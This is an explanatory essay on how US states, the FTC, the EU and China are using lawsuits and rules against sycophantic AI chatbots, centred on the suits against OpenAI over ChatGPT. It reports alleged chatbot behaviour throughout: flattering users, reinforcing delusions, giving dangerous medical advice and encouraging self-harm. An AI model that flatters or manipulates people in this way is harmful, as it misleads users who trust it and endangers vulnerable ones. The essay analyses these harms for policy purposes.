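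The states argue that ChatGPT's design causes harm by making it agreeable. According to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*, they reason that a reassuring chatbot earns a user's confidence, so its advice carries more weight when that user is vulnerable. The states say ChatGPT has then given dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and encouraged people to hurt themselves or others. Experiments on flattery give some support to the claim about confidence, since people trusted agreeable assistants more. Whether that trust led to serious harm depends on individual cases, which the courts have yet to examine.

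The states are using their consumer protection laws rather than relying mainly on the law of defective products. Iowa, for example, invokes its Consumer Fraud Act, while Arizona challenges how OpenAI both built and marketed ChatGPT. In general, a state must show that a company's statements, or its silence about something important, were likely to mislead consumers. It usually doesn't have to trace a particular injury to a particular answer. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a Platformer report, points out that the outcome may therefore depend on whether judges and juries think OpenAI told the truth about its product.

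This approach lets the states avoid the argument about motive. They allege deliberate design, whereas OpenAI attributes its worst episode of sycophancy to a bad mix of reward signals. A court could accept OpenAI's explanation and still find that the company promised a safer product than it knew it had. That finding would depend heavily on what employees knew and when. OpenAI and some of its employees have given different accounts of whether anyone identified the flattery before the April 2025 launch. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over documents, so the test results and weights that outsiders lack could become evidence, though courts may keep some of it sealed.

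The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT. Some also want the courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values, a demand that has little to do with flattery.

OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young people that many competitors lack, including parental controls and break reminders, and that it introduced a set of features called ChatGPT for Teens in August. The company told Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. OpenAI can use this figure to answer a charge of excessive use by typical teenagers, but not the charge that ChatGPT misleads the people who trust it, and the figure doesn't cover adults.

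Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June. According to Shanley's *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*, the state argues in its 83-page complaint that OpenAI built ChatGPT to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" to increase engagement and subscription revenue. Critics make a similar argument about incentives. Florida applies it to subscription revenue, which OpenAI's executives have cited as a reason to trust them.

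According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, Florida's evidence of flattery includes OpenAI's own admission about GPT-4o and a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". The ratio is weak evidence by itself, because "yes" is often the right answer, such as when someone asks for a recipe. The admission is more useful to Florida, but OpenAI made it within days of the launch, which makes it harder to argue that the company went on hiding the problem.

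In November, California filed a separate suit alleging that OpenAI developed AI without adequate safeguards (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). Forty-two states led by New York are also investigating the company over product safety and privacy. None of the state suits has produced a judgment on whether designing a chatbot to be agreeable breaks the law.

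### What the Meta cases offer, and the free-speech defence

The states can copy New Mexico's recent success against Meta. A jury there ordered the company to pay $375 million in civil penalties for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they weren't. In August 2026 a judge ordered a further $567 million in relief, bringing the total to $942 million. The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligently designing addictive platforms.

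These verdicts support different kinds of claim. New Mexico punished Meta for what it told the public, while the Los Angeles jury found fault with the product's design. The eight states are mostly following New Mexico, but they also draw on the Los Angeles case in their argument about agreeableness.

Meta also agreed in August to a settlement worth up to $18 billion, which ended a trial over teenage addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. It promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, then urged competitors to adopt similar ones, Levy reports. A company that changes its product alone may lose users to its rivals, so it has reason to want them bound by the same rules. OpenAI seems to have the same worry, since it says policies should apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company". It is right on this point, because a settlement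 binds only the company that signs it, while a law covers every competitor in the state.

Newsroom America expects OpenAI to argue in court that ChatGPT's answers are speech protected by the First Amendment, that the people who came to harm were already in crisis, and that it has since added safeguards. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, so OpenAI can't easily use it to defend false statements about safety. It has a stronger First Amendment argument against an order or statute that dictates what an assistant may tell its users.

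That makes flattery harder to regulate than the features of social media. A court can order a platform to turn off autoplay without restricting any video. But an assistant's flattery is in the words of its answers, so banning it means regulating content. New York's ban is therefore more open to a free-speech challenge than California's limits on session length. The law on chatbots is still unsettled. In May 2025, in a bereaved mother's case against the companion app Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, but that ruling doesn't bind other courts.

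### Federal, European and Chinese rules

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its questions address the link between revenue and design more directly than anything in the state statutes, but an inquiry doesn't require companies to change their products.

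Congress has done little, and President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, according to Levy. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws.

The European Union's AI Act has banned manipulative AI since February 2025, and the ban protects adults as well as children. It applies only when a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead the person to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

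A regulator could try to apply this to a chatbot that talks a lonely man out of seeing his family. It would be much harder to apply to one that leaves a student overrating her essays, because she may not have made any decision and the harm may be slight. The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, which is meant to address dark patterns and addictive design, could set a lower threshold. The European Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to it before it could become law.

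China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would bar providers from designing services with the goal of replacing users' social contact, controlling them psychologically or inducing dependence, and would require providers to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. The ban on these goals applies to adults too. It comes closer than any of the American laws to regulating a company's aims, though a company could avoid it on paper by stating a different goal.

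### Comparing the legal tools

The earlier example of a launch decision shows how the approaches differ. The company wants to launch version B, which has higher retention than version A but a confidence gap of four marks instead of one.

| Tool | Existing example | Would it stop version B? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on features | New York's S9051B | For minors, if flattery causes the overestimate | Vague terms and free-speech challenges |
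| Risk assessment and audit | California's SB 1119 | Only if the company finds a listed harm to children | The company designs the tests, and the public sees a summary |
| Disclosure of metrics | None of the New York or California laws above | Not directly, but buyers and regulators would see the gap | Companies can choose flattering measures |
| Liability | The states' suits against OpenAI | Only after launch, and only if the company misled people or broke another duty | Slow, and suited to serious harm |

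A ban works fastest when a regulator can recognise a violation by reading a conversation, so it suits a rule like "don't tell a child to keep this secret" better than "don't make a child overconfident". In the experiments on self-assessment, people who used assistants overestimated their test scores even though nobody had told the assistants to flatter them. If B's users are overconfident because its answers are long and polished, no single reply breaks New York's ban.

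Auditors can examine the whole product, including tests of how it behaves with many users. But the California audit checks compliance with the state's list of duties, so an auditor who found a large confidence gap would have no requirement to judge it against. Audits would be more useful if lawmakers also required companies to report that gap before launch. California has partly adopted the audits of models' behaviour that Cheng and colleagues suggested, but measuring users as well would show whether that behaviour mattered.

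Disclosure is the cheapest tool and the least developed. Requiring companies to publish retention alone would do little good, because high retention attracts investors and can come from either help or flattery. If companies also had to publish the confidence gap, the difference between the marks users expect and the marks they get, people could see when it rises with retention. This would also strengthen liability. A company's claim that its assistant is "less sycophantic" is too loose to test easily, but a company that reports a gap of one mark when its own data show four has made a false statement of fact.

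With liability, lawmakers don't have to predict every bad design. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that existing consumer laws apply to AI. But lawsuits are slow: states sued Meta in 2023 and settled in 2026, and an AI company might release a dozen models in three years. Liability also works best when one person's harm is severe and documented, but overconfidence causes small losses to millions of people, most of whom don't know about them.

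### The adult who is merely overconfident

Suppose a 45-year-old woman asks ChatGPT about her plan to open a second café. It calls the plan strong and doesn't mention that the rent is far too high. She signs the lease and loses $40,000. She isn't delusional or dependent on the chatbot, and she used it for perhaps twenty minutes.

In New York, a company's assistant may flatter an adult once the company has checked her age. Until then she has the same protection as a child, so refusing the age check may be the surest way for an adult to get an assistant that is legally forbidden to flatter her. California lets companies either determine users' ages or apply the children's protections to everyone. If they determine ages, adults get only the notice about AI and the suicide protocol, so a company that wanted to keep flattering adults would choose that option.

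Consumer protection law does cover her, but she or the state would still have to identify something misleading that OpenAI told customers, and a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes would help the company's defence. The state suits mention deceived adults, but their examples are mostly delusions, medical advice and violence. Florida's suit comes closest to describing a loss of competence. It alleges that OpenAI failed to warn users about the risk of "cognitive decline", according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, but this refers to declining ability rather than an inflated opinion of one's ability.

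Under European law, $40,000 might well count as a significant harm, but it would be hard to show that the assistant used a manipulative or deceptive technique rather than just giving bad advice in a friendly tone. If the woman had signed nothing and only come away thinking she was better at business than she is, none of these laws would give her a claim.

There are reasonable arguments against restricting how AI assistants talk to adults. Adults may want a warm assistant, they often take bad advice from friends, and few people would trust a government to decide how much praise a business plan deserves. These arguments apply less to disclosure rules, which would still let companies offer flattering assistants to customers who enjoy them. American courts also tend to be more tolerant of rules that require sellers to state plain facts than of rules that restrict their speech. If the café owner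 had known that people typically overrate their business plans after using this assistant, she might have shown the lease to her accountant.
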